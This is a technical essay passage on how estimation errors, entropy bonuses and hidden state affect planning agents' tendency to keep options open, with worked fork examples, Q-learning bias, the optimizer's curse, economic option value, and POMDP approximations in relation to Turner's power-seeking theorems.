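Q-learning computes each value from another estimated value, so the bias can accumulate. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and that every state on the way has five equally good actions with $\varepsilon=0.3$. Each of these states then adds a bias of 0.2 before discounting. At $\gamma=0.9$, the action that reaches the goal has a value of 1. The action before it should have a value of 0.9 but gets $0.9\times(1+0.2)=1.08$, and the one before that should have 0.81 but gets 1.15. The estimates keep rising with distance, towards 1.8, so the agent rates states far from the goal above the goal itself. It would put off reaching the goal because every further step seems to offer another valuable choice.

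Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs when $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the bias before discounting. This limit is 0.83 in the example. The calculation assumes the maximum bias at every step, but a single biased update can cause the reversal. On a 60-step route with five actions, even if all the later values are correct, the first step is ranked correctly only if the errors stay below about 0.0094.

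Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction with a simulated robot that had five actions and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best learning method worked at moderate discount factors and failed completely at $\gamma=0.98$. In one of the less successful networks, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no reward was above 1, which is strong evidence of overestimation. The failure at high $\gamma$ is weaker evidence, because a high discount factor also makes learning harder in other ways and they did not test a version without the bias.

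This limits how much a longer horizon can help an agent that learns its values. On the fork, raising $\gamma$ makes an agent with exact values respond to real options further away, but if the values are noisy, the agent also responds to options that appear only because of the noise.

### The optimizer's curse

The same bias affects people who compare projects or policies. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named it after the disappointment that follows when someone picks the alternative with the highest estimated value. In the paper's illustration (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*), three alternatives are all worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten alternatives it would average 1.54, and with thirty about 2.04. Normal errors have no upper limit,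 so the bias keeps growing with the number of alternatives, though slowly.

The disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values get further apart, but more slowly than the original paper claimed. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 when they are two apart. These figures reflect wrong choices as well as overestimation, because Smith and Winkler compare the estimate with the true value of the alternative chosen, which may not be the best one. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the decision-maker picks a worse alternative 27 per cent of the time, and this accounts for at least half of the disappointment.

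The usual remedy is to use Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to online experiments, where companies launch the changes that tested best and so tend to overestimate their effects.

On the fork, the effect of the correction depends on the planner's prior beliefs. Suppose it believes that the rewards at J are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The correction then shrinks an estimate of 0.84 to 0.77, because the true reward can't exceed 1, but leaves estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 unchanged. It therefore never changes whether an option looks better than L, and with nine options the planner still goes right 97 per cent of the time. This is sensible given its beliefs, since nine independent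 rewards would rarely all be 0.6. The correction makes the planner right on average over the goals it expects, but the planner can still go wrong at a junction where the options are much more alike than it expected.

A planner can do better if it also learns how similar the options at a junction tend to be. If it concludes from the nine estimates that the options are all alike, it can average them, and it then goes right only about 4 per cent of the time. Statisticians call a model hierarchical if it learns about the group as well as its members. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper used a hierarchical analysis, as did a similar paper by the blogger a year later.

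### Double and pessimistic estimates

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) removed the upward bias without using prior beliefs. The agent keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. It uses one set to pick the best action in the next state and the other to value that action. An action that looks best in the first set by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second. In the example, J's estimate averages 0.6 whether there are two options or nine.

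This method can instead underestimate a junction's value. Suppose that R1 is worth 0.8 and R2 is worth 0.6, again with $\varepsilon=0.3$. The first set of estimates ranks R2 higher 22 per cent of the time, so the double estimate of J averages 0.76, while the highest single estimate averages 0.83. If L is worth 0.78, a planner using the double estimate will tend to go left and miss the better outcome. But if the agent will still have only one such noisy set of estimates when it reaches J, it can expect to get 0.76 there. The double estimate is then too low as an estimate of the junction's optimal value but correct as its value to this agent, much like suboptimal POWER.

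Other methods deliberately lower the value estimates. Thrun and Schwartz suggested adding a penalty to each action to cancel the expected bias, or making the learner predict low values where it has little data. A common later approach is to keep two estimates and use the lower one. If L is known exactly and the planner does this for each option before taking the best result, the example changes as follows.

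| How the planner values J | 2 options | 5 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Double estimate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest of the lower estimates | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The entries are probabilities of going right. Pessimism about each option helps most when there are few options. With nine, the planner goes right more often than not, because pessimism lowers the estimates but the planner still picks the option with the luckiest result.

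Pessimism can also reverse a preference that was correct. Return to uniform rewards, and let a patient planner know all three final rewards exactly but subtract a penalty $\delta$ from R1 and R2. It goes right with probability

$$\frac23-\delta+\frac{\delta^3}{3}.$$

A penalty of 0.17 brings this down to 1/2, and a penalty of 0.3 brings it down to 0.38. An equal penalty on L would cancel out, so the reversal requires a larger penalty on the options on the right than on L. That can easily happen when the penalty depends on the amount of data. If an agent explores both branches equally, it visits L about twice as often as R1 or R2. With more final states on the right, it has even less data on each, so the right branch can look worse because it has more options.

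### Playing chess with random evaluations

In the extreme case, a planner's value estimates consist entirely of error. Beal and Smith (1994), in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, had a program assign random scores to the positions at the end of its search. The program played at random when it searched one half-move ahead, but its strength rose rapidly as it searched deeper.

A deeper search can also find checkmates, which would help a program with any evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith controlled for this by using an opponent that searched to the same depth but scored all unfinished positions as zero and broke ties at random. They also added random numbers worth less than a pawn to an ordinary count of the pieces. At a depth of five half-moves, the program with the random numbers scored 63 per cent against the same program without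 them, and 97 per cent when both also followed sequences of captures to the end.

The proposed explanation is mobility. When it is the program's turn to move, it uses the highest of the random scores, which tends to be higher when it has more moves. When it is the opponent's turn, the program uses the lowest score, which tends to be lower when the opponent has more moves. Suppose one move allows a single reply, another allows three, and the search ends after the reply. The second move gets a lower score whenever the lowest of the four random scores belongs to one of its three replies, so the program picks the first move three times in four.

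The fork gives the same result without an opponent. A planner that assigns a random number to each final state goes right with probability 2/3, as does a perfect planner with a random goal. The random numbers are in effect a random goal, which Beal and Smith's program pursues as well as its search depth allows. Because the program draws new numbers for each search, it has no lasting goal, but it still keeps moving towards positions with more choices.

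*The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) proves that a minimax search with random scores is more likely to choose a move that dominates another than the move it dominates. One move dominates another if, at every later depth, it gives the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer, and the two moves differ at some depth. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move have the same number of moves. In the paper's example, move A allows two replies with three moves after each, and move B allows three replies with two moves after each. With finely graded random scores, the program chooses A about 75 per cent of the time.

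The theorem does not determine which move the program favours when neither move dominates. If B allows the opponent only one reply, after which the player still has two moves, B restricts the opponent more than A does but leaves the player less choice. Levene and Fenner find that the program then slightly favours A if the random scores take only two values, and B if they take three or more. So the program does not always maximise any single count of moves. It has no preference in a tree where every position has the same number of moves.

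Levene and Fenner assume that mobility helps win games, and these results don't prove it. They support the assumption with an earlier study of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between winning and having more choices. In chess, a player with more pieces usually has more moves, so some of the benefit may come from protecting pieces. But the random part still helped in the version with a piece count, where both programs already valued their pieces, which suggests that protecting pieces doesn't explain all of the benefit.

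Go would provide a better test. *An Answer* (Beal, 1994) points out that both players in Go have nearly the same number of moves, which falls steadily as the board fills. If mobility explains the benefit, purely random scores shouldn't help in Go. Beal expected the benefit to return if the score included captured stones, but he hadn't run the experiment. Informal chess tests have given conflicting estimates of the effect's strength. In the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Robert Hyatt puts his program Crafty at about 1800 Elo with purely random evaluation, roughly the level of a good club player, while Daniel Shawul reports that his own test didn't come close to 1000. Participants also disagreed about whether a small amount of real evaluation remained in the program and whether shortcuts in the search distorted the results.

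### Planners that value randomness

Some planners add a bonus for choice on purpose. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives credit for reward and also for making its own actions unpredictable. If it takes action $i$, worth $Q_i$, with probability $p_i$, it maximises

$$\sum_i p_iQ_i-T\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where the second term is $T$ times the entropy of its choice. The best probabilities are those of the Boltzmann rule at temperature $T$, and the maximum is the soft value

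$$V=T\log\sum_i e^{Q_i/T}.$$

For $m$ actions of equal value $Q$, the soft value at temperature $T$ is $Q+T\log m$. In the example with L at 0.7 and every option at J worth 0.6, a temperature of 0.1 gives J a soft value of 0.67 with two options, 0.76 with five and 0.82 with nine. With nine options, the agent goes right to J 77 per cent of the time, although it estimates every option's value correctly.

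These values look much like the ones that errors produce. If the estimates have independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, with mean zero and scale $T$, the highest estimate averages exactly the soft value. But an agent with errors expects reward that it won't get. More data will reduce its bias, and a second set of estimates can remove it. The soft planner gets everything it expects, because unpredictability is part of what it values. Better estimates don't change its preference, and only a lower temperature weakens it. The soft planner also gets the bonus at every step where it has a choice, so it values a state where it can keep choosing among many equal actions more than one where it chooses once.

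Soft values also restore the link between choosing steps and choosing outcomes. A Boltzmann chooser that values J at its better final state goes right with probability close to 1/2 at high temperatures. If it uses J's soft value instead, its probability of going right is

$$\frac{e^{R_1/T}+e^{R_2/T}}{e^{L/T}+e^{R_1/T}+e^{R_2/T}},$$

which is the same as if it had applied the rule once to all three final states. Averaged over random goals, this stays at 2/3 at every temperature. The results for retargetable rules therefore apply to this agent even though it acts one step at a time. The bonus of $T\log m$ is exactly large enough to make it count every outcome behind a branch.

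## Hidden state and the value of options

An agent gains little from having two exits open if it can't tell them apart. The planners discussed so far might misjudge how good R1 is, but any of them could go to J, choose R1 and arrive there. If part of the state is hidden, an agent at J may have both exits available and still take the wrong one. Hidden state can also make open options more valuable, because it gives an agent that expects to learn something a reason to postpone its choice.

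### Acting on beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world changes from state to state as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to such problems. The model adds a function $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

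$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The usual teaching example is the tiger problem, described here with numbers from R-universe, a repository of statistical software. A tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and treasure is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which indicates the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. Opening a door immediately is worth −45 on average. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5. A second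 report from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the value to 6.7. If the game ends when a door opens and there is no discounting, the best plan is to listen until one door has three more reports than the other. This takes about 4.2 listens and earns 5.2 on average. An agent that could see the tiger would open the treasure door at once.

The current belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its future choices, so a POMDP can be converted into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward of a belief $b$ is the average reward under it, $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$, and the probability of moving to a new belief is the probability of the observations that produce it. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* explains that plans have to refer to beliefs because the agent can't observe the world's states directly. Even with only two hidden states, the probability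 assigned to one of them can be any number from 0 to 1, so practical solvers usually approximate.

### What a later choice is worth

Let $U(a)$ be the uncertain value of choosing $a$, and let $o$ be an observation that arrives before the agent has to choose. The option value is the expected value of the best choice after observing, minus the value of the best choice made now:

$$\text{option value}=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\mid o\big)\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\big).$$

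This is never negative, because the agent can ignore the observation. It is zero if no possible observation would change the choice.

Suppose the agent in the fork knows its goal but not which exit from J leads to R1 and which to R2. The two arrangements are equally likely. At J it receives a signal that identifies the exits correctly with probability $q \ge \tfrac12$. If the larger reward is $M$ and the smaller is $m$, following the signal is worth $qM+(1-q)m$, while committing to an exit before receiving it is worth $(M+m)/2$. The option value is the difference, $(q-\tfrac12)(M-m)$.

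A patient planner goes right if following the signal is worth more than L. With uniform rewards, $M$ averages 2/3 and $m$ averages 1/3, so the probability of going right is

$$q\cdot\tfrac23+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac13=\frac{1+q}{3}.$$

It is 1/2 when the signal carries no information, 0.57 at $q=0.7$, and 2/3 when the signal is perfect. The average value of J is the same number, so J's POWER, calculated from what the agent can achieve with its limited information, also rises with the signal's accuracy.

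More exits help only if the signal can distinguish them. Suppose J has $N$ exits and the agent's information leads it to the best final state with probability $q$, and otherwise to one of the others at random. It then goes right with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1+q}{2},$$

which is 0.85 for a thousand exits at $q=0.7$. But a signal that picks out one exit in a thousand needs at least a thousand possible values. A signal with two values can direct the agent to at most two different exits. The best it can do is identify the better of those two, so the probability of going right can't exceed 2/3 however many exits there are. With $k$ signal values the limit is $k/(k+1)$.

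In these examples the agent knew what each final state was worth. Thorstad notes that agents generally have only credences over possible reward functions. A POMDP can represent this uncertainty by making the rewards part of the hidden state. Suppose the exits are marked again, and the agent learns the rewards at R1 and R2 when it reaches J, but learns L's reward only when it reaches L.

| Rewards known at the start | Probability of going right |
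|---|---|
| All three | 2/3 |
| L only | 2/3 |
| R1 and R2 only | 3/4 |
| None | 1 |

An agent that knows none of the rewards expects 1/2 from going left and 2/3 from going right, so it always goes right. If J revealed nothing, the agent would be indifferent. Not knowing its rewards therefore strengthens this agent's tendency to keep options open, provided it learns them before the final choice. The tendency is weaker if the agent doesn't know which exit is which.

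### Why the swap argument fails

When the exits are unmarked, the agent can no longer choose R1 or R2 for certain. At $q=0.7$, going left always leads to L, while going right and using the signal gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching one of R1 and R2 and a 30 per cent chance of reaching the other. Turner's counterexample to counting options uses these same lotteries, and the branch with more options in it contained no copy of the other branch.

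The effect on an orbit is easy to calculate. Take any three distinct rewards and assign them to the final states in all six ways. The agent goes left in the two assignments where L has the highest reward and right in the two where L has the lowest. If L has the middle reward, the agent goes right only if

$$q\cdot\text{highest}+(1-q)\cdot\text{lowest}>\text{middle}.$$

Apart from exact ties, each orbit therefore favours right by four to two or left by four to two. With rewards 10, 5 and 0 and $q=0.7$, the signal is worth 7 when L is worth 5, so the orbit favours right. With rewards 10, 9 and 0, the signal is still worth 7 when L is worth 9, so the orbit favours left. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so a fraction $q$ of orbits favours right and the rest favour left.

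In the 2021 theorems, "most" means that in every orbit at least as many goals favour the larger branch as the smaller one. On this fork that is false for every $q$ below 1, because some goals have a middle reward very close to the highest. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise to partially observable worlds. Here they do so on average over uniform goals, for any $q$ above 1/2, but not in the theorems' sense of "most".

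The observations can also be asymmetrical even when the physical layout is symmetrical. Suppose the left branch now leads to a junction with two marked exits, each to its own final state, and the right branch has at least as many exits. For uniform rewards, the table gives the probability that a patient planner goes right, depending on whether the exits on the right are marked.

| Exits on the right | Marked | Unmarked, no signal |
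|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

Without markings, the right branch is worth the average of its final states, and extra exits only bring that average closer to 1/2. The left branch is worth the better of its two known final states, which is usually higher. With two exits on each side, swapping the rewards between the branches would be a symmetry if the agent could see everything. It isn't one here, because the swap moves the good outcomes to the right branch, where the agent can't identify them. A swap of hidden states preserves the problem only if the observations can be relabelled to match, with all their probabilities unchanged, and the starting belief has the same symmetry.

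Converting the POMDP into an MDP over beliefs doesn't remove this difficulty. Applying the theorems would then mean permuting rewards among beliefs, but the rewards of the hidden states determine the reward of each belief. The reward of a fifty-fifty belief between two states must be the average of the rewards for being certain of each. Free permutation would include goals that reward the fifty-fifty belief more than certainty about either state, and an agent with such a goal would prefer to remain ignorant. Some agent might have such goals, but they are not about the hidden world, and counting them doesn't help us predict agents that care about it.

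The other obstacle is that the 2021 theorems assume a finite number of states, and the space of beliefs is infinite. This seems less serious for short problems. From a given starting belief, a finite number of observations over a fixed number of steps can produce only finitely many beliefs, and the fork needs only a few. It matters more for Theorem 6.13, which concerns where an agent ends up in the long run. In the tiger problem, an agent that kept listening could keep reaching new beliefs.

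### What the 2022 result covers

When Turner announced *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he said its results no longer required full observability, optimal policies or finitely many options. The paper itself is more guarded, stating that its main theorem doesn't assume a finite environment but that the authors "currently do not see how to apply that result" to cases such as POMDPs with infinitely many states.

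The two statements are compatible. Theorem 3.6 concerns a decision procedure and its settings, and its wording does not refer to states or what the agent can see. But applying it requires showing that enough swaps turn every setting that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Hidden state can make this condition false, as on the fork with unmarked exits, or very hard to check. The announcement is accurate about the theorem's assumptions, but readers could easily conclude from it that the tendency has been proved for partially observable worlds in general.

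The paper does cover some goals defined on observations. In its analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, reward depends on the screen rather than on the game's full internal state, and the agent maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. Many more screens are reachable by leaving the first room than by staying in it. If $n$ is the ratio of these two numbers, rounded down, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. The hidden parts of the game don't affect this count, because the goal and the outcomes are both defined without them.

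This is a rather mild form of partial observability. The game is deterministic and the agent starts from a fixed state, so a perfect planner knows which screen any sequence of actions will produce. When the results of actions are uncertain, the agent chooses among lotteries over observations, and the paper's general results require that the swaps leave the list of available lotteries unchanged. On the fork with unmarked exits, exchanging L with R1 would turn "L for certain" into "R1 for certain", which isn't on the list. Attaching the rewards to what the agent sees at the end doesn't change this, and it can also merge options: if R1 and R2 look the same, the right branch has one observable outcome, and the probability of going right is 1/2.

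Agents still tend to keep options open under real uncertainty if it affects every branch alike. Suppose the left branch leads to a junction with two unmarked exits, and the right branch offers a choice between two such junctions. Each junction has its own pair of final states and a signal of the same accuracy $q$. Swapping the left pair with either right pair leaves the list of lotteries unchanged, so the right branch contains two copies of the left. At least twice as many goals in every orbit therefore favour right as favour left, and for uniform rewards the agent goes right with probability 2/3 at any $q$. A less accurate signal lowers the reward the agent can expect from each junction, but by the same amount on average, so the comparison doesn't change.

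### Irreversible choice in economics

Economists had studied the value of waiting for information long before these theorems. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* showed that a planner considering an irreversible development will develop too readily if it replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages and ignores what it will learn.

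Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam is worth 5 today or 4 next year. The intact valley will turn out to be worth either 9 or 0, with equal probability, and the planner will find out which before next year. The valley is worth 4.5 on average, so a planner who ignores the coming information builds the dam now. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth 9 and otherwise build the dam for 4, and so gets 6.5 on average. The difference of 2 between 6.5 and 4.5 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. (Economists already used "option value" for a premium related to risk aversion.) It is the same quantity as in the formula for the fork, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner in this example cares only about averages.

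Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, generalize this in a model of sequential decisions where the value of flexibility depends on how much information the agent expects to receive. They apply the model to the demand for money. Someone who holds cash gives up the return on an investment but can still choose whatever later turns out to be best, much as an agent at J can.

Information is also worth more to an agent that can act on it. If the agent on the fork knows none of the rewards, learning them all is worth 1/4 while it can still choose any of the three final states. It is worth 1/6 at J, where two are left, and nothing at L, where the agent has no choice left. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* uses the value of perfect information with full flexibility, here 1/4, as an upper limit for agents with less flexibility.

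Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined when an agent that expects better information should keep more options open. He calls one signal more informative than another if every user does at least as well with it, whatever the decision. On the fork, raising $q$ makes the signal more informative in this sense.

For an all-or-nothing commitment, the expected result always holds. Later information doesn't affect the value of committing now, because the agent can no longer respond to it. Better information can raise the value of staying flexible but never lower it, so an agent that would stay flexible with a poorer signal will also do so with a better one. This is why raising $q$ in the original fork, where L is a complete commitment, never makes an agent switch from right to left. The argument doesn't apply when both branches leave something to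 decide. In that case, better markings on the exits of the smaller branch can make the agent switch to it from the larger one.

### When better information reduces flexibility

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much land to leave unbuilt or how much money to save. Let $x$ be the amount the agent preserves now, and let $W(x,b)$ be the expected value of everything that follows if it chooses as well as possible with belief $b$. Epstein's main theorem concerns the marginal value $\partial W/\partial x$, the gain from preserving slightly more:

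- If the marginal value is convex in $b$, a more informative signal makes the agent preserve at least as much.
- If it is concave, the agent preserves at most as much.
- If it is neither, the result depends on the signal.

The theorem assumes that $W$ is smooth and concave in $x$. The first two cases hold because a better signal spreads the agent's later beliefs more widely around the same starting belief, which raises the average of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one.

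In one of Epstein's examples, a planner divides farmland between farms and roads. It can pave more farmland later but can't turn road back into farmland. If it later wants more road, preserving an extra field now has no marginal value. If it wants more farmland than it has left, the extra field's value is linear in the planner's belief. The marginal value is therefore the larger of zero and this linear function. This maximum is convex in the belief, so expecting better information makes the planner pave less. But being able to tell two messages apart doesn't affect today's decision if both would lead the planner to build more road, or if both would make it wish it had paved less.

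Saving gives the opposite result for some people, even though saving more keeps open every later spending plan that saving less would allow. Suppose someone has 1,000 to spend over three periods and cares equally about each. Savings earn nothing between the first and second periods, then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter of their value between the second and third, with equal probability. The person may learn which will happen before deciding how much to spend in the second period. The table shows how much they save in the first period at three levels of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as spending rises.

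| Relative risk aversion | Saves if it learns nothing | Saves if it learns the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 719 | 738 |
| 1 | 667 | 667 |
| 2 | 711 | 703 |

These amounts come from direct calculation, but they follow Epstein's pattern, in which better information raises saving in this kind of problem if relative risk aversion is below 1 and lowers it if it is above 1. Information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the person better off in later periods, which is a reason to spend more today. The second effect is stronger for someone with high risk aversion, because they want to spend similar amounts in each period.

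The calculation at a risk aversion of 2 is short. The benefit of spending $c$ is then $-1/c$. With $x$ saved, the best the person can expect from the last two periods is $-A/x$, where $A$ is about 6.04 without the information and 5.63 with it. Maximising $-1/(1000-x)-A/x$ gives

$$x=1000\,\frac{\sqrt A}{1+\sqrt A},$$

which falls when $A$ does. The information always helps, since $-A/x$ rises at every level of saving. But it helps by about $0.42/x$, so a person who has saved less gains more from it.

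That feature distinguishes the saver from the agent on the fork. In *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that expected information favours flexibility more widely than economists generally recognised. They also extend Epstein's theorem to problems in which the benefits in one period depend on choices in another. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a version of the same work, states in its abstract that the effect holds if the value of information increases with the degree of flexibility. This condition holds on the fork, where information about the final states is valuable at J and worthless at L, but it fails for the saver with a risk aversion of 2. According to the same abstract, the effect fails when people are reluctant to substitute spending in one period for spending in another, which in Epstein's model means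 high risk aversion.

Epstein finds a similar split for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers after learning more about the price. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of better information makes the firm order fewer machines and rely on hiring later. If workers can't easily replace machines, the firm may order more of them, because if the price turns out to be high, extra workers will be of little use without machines.

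Goals like the saver's are also possible in an MDP or POMDP, because the state can include how much the agent has just spent and the reward can be any function of the state. An agent that manages a stock of money, fuel or computing time may therefore keep less in reserve when it expects better information, even if it plans perfectly and has correct beliefs.

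## Approximate planning under hidden state

The answer $(1+q)/3$ for the fork with unmarked exits assumes that the agent considers every belief it might have at J and the best choice under each. This takes two lines of algebra for the fork but is infeasible in most larger problems. Practical planners therefore approximate the value of later information, and the approximation they use largely determines how much an open option seems to be worth.

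### Why planners need shortcuts

In a problem with a fixed number of steps, a complete plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. The value of such a plan is a linear function of the agent's belief, and the best achievable value at each belief is the highest of these functions. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains that with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, one extra step turns $k$ functions into as many as $|A|k^{|O|}$. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, one function becomes 3, then 27, then 2,187, and after four steps more than 14 million. Many of these are never the highest for any belief, but working out which ones to discard is intractable too.

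For finite horizons, finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. For an infinite horizon with discounting, the corresponding yes-or-no question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. These are worst-case results. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) describes solvers that find policies for increasingly large problems. Some of these solvers also calculate an upper limit on what any policy could achieve.

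### Too much foresight or too little

The QMDP method acts as if the agent's uncertainty will last for only one more step.

1. It solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state. This gives $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting perfectly with full sight.
2. It averages these values over the agent's current belief, $Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$.
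3. It takes the action with the highest average, updates the belief with the real observation and repeats the second step.

At the start of the fork, the agent doesn't know which exit from J leads where. In either arrangement, an agent that knew where the exits led would get $M$, the larger of R1 and R2, by going right. QMDP therefore values the right branch at $M$ and goes right with probability 2/3, even if the signal at J gives no information. At J, the agent can expect only $qM+(1-q)m$, where $m$ is the smaller reward.

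Hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each of several possible versions of the world, as if the agent had known in advance which one it was in. It then takes the first action with the best average result. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) groups it with QMDP because both methods solve fully observed problems and average the answers. On the fork, it also values the right branch at $M$.

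The usual version of hindsight optimisation also fixes future chance events in advance, which adds another error. Suppose that each exit from J leads to R1 or R2 depending on its own fair coin, tossed after the agent chooses an exit. J is then worth $(M+m)/2$. But in three of the four possible pairs of tosses, at least one exit leads to the better state, so hindsight optimisation values J at $\tfrac34M+\tfrac14m$. It goes right with probability 0.58 instead of 1/2 because it values J as if the agent could see the tosses before choosing an exit.

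An open-loop planner errs in the other direction. It picks a sequence of actions in advance and values it as if the agent will observe nothing along the way. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) says that AI planning traditionally worked like this, often on the assumption that the agent knows its starting state and can predict every event. Under that assumption, a fixed sequence is as good as any other plan. Montezuma's Revenge, as Turner and Tadepalli model it, satisfies the assumption, but the fork with unmarked exits doesn't. At the fork, a fixed sequence takes the same exit whatever the signal indicates. The sequence is therefore worth $(M+m)/2$, so the open-loop planner goes right with probability 1/2 regardless of $q$.

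The table compares the three planners. The last two columns show how much each shortcut reduces the average final reward if the agent plans again at J and uses the signal there.

| $q$ | QMDP | Exact | Open-loop | Cost of QMDP | Cost of open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
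| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.021 |

QMDP loses $(1-q)^2/12$ and the other shortcut loses $(q-\tfrac12)^2/12$, so QMDP is better only if the signal is right more than three times in four. Both losses are small because the agent chooses wrongly under a shortcut only when the two branches have similar values.

They can be larger elsewhere. In the earlier case of two marked exits on the left and a thousand unmarked ones on the right, an exact planner goes right for only a quarter of goals and gets 0.71 on average. QMDP goes right 99.8 per cent of the time and gets about 0.50, because it counts a thousand options that the agent can't use.

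### Upper and lower bounds

Hauskrecht proves a general ordering of these estimates. For every belief,

$$V_{\text{open-loop}}\le V^*\le V_{\text{FIB}}\le V_{\text{QMDP}}\le V_{\text{MDP}}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the exact value. The fast informed bound, $V_{\text{FIB}}$, assumes that the agent learns each state one step late, and $V_{\text{MDP}}$ assumes that it can already see the present state. The formulas differ only in where they maximize and where they average. Choosing the best action separately for each state gives a value at least as high as choosing one action for all of them. At J, for example, $V_{\text{MDP}}$ is $M$ because it allows a different exit for each arrangement. QMDP must pick one exit for the current belief, so it gets the correct value, $qM+(1-q)m$.

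The ordering concerns values, so a tighter bound doesn't guarantee better behaviour. For example, a planner that overvalues every branch by the same amount still chooses correctly. Hauskrecht tested several of these methods on a maze of 20 rooms in which a robot's moves and sensors were unreliable. The fast informed bound led to better control on average than the other two upper bounds, but he stresses that no theory explains this result and that it may not hold elsewhere.

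### Options without the information to use them

Suppose the fork has a map at the start that shows where each exit leads, but J itself gives no signal. Reading the map reduces the reward very slightly. An exact planner reads it unless L is clearly better, and averages almost 3/4. QMDP never reads it before going right, because it assumes the exits will be known by the time it reaches J. It goes right for the same two-thirds of goals as a planner that sees everything, but then has to guess which exit to take. It averages 0.625, less than the 0.646 an exact planner averages without a map.

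QMDP keeps options open because it assumes the agent will be able to use them. It treats every action as if it will reveal the full state, so it gives no extra value to actions that actually provide information. Arora and colleagues prove that a planner that skips an informative action loses at least the value of the information minus the action's cost.

In an example from Krale and colleagues, an agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in, for a reward of 1 if it is right. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and has a 20 per cent chance of switching the state. Guessing is worth 0.5, and waiting can't improve on that. QMDP's estimate for waiting is $\gamma$, which is at least 0.9 in the example, so an agent that followed it would wait forever and receive no reward. The fast informed bound gives $0.8\gamma$ for waiting, and Krale and colleagues' tighter bound, which assumes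 a delay of two steps, gives $0.68\gamma^2$. Both are still above 0.5. Krale and colleagues use these bounds as starting points for a solver that then improves them, so the final policy need not contain the mistake.

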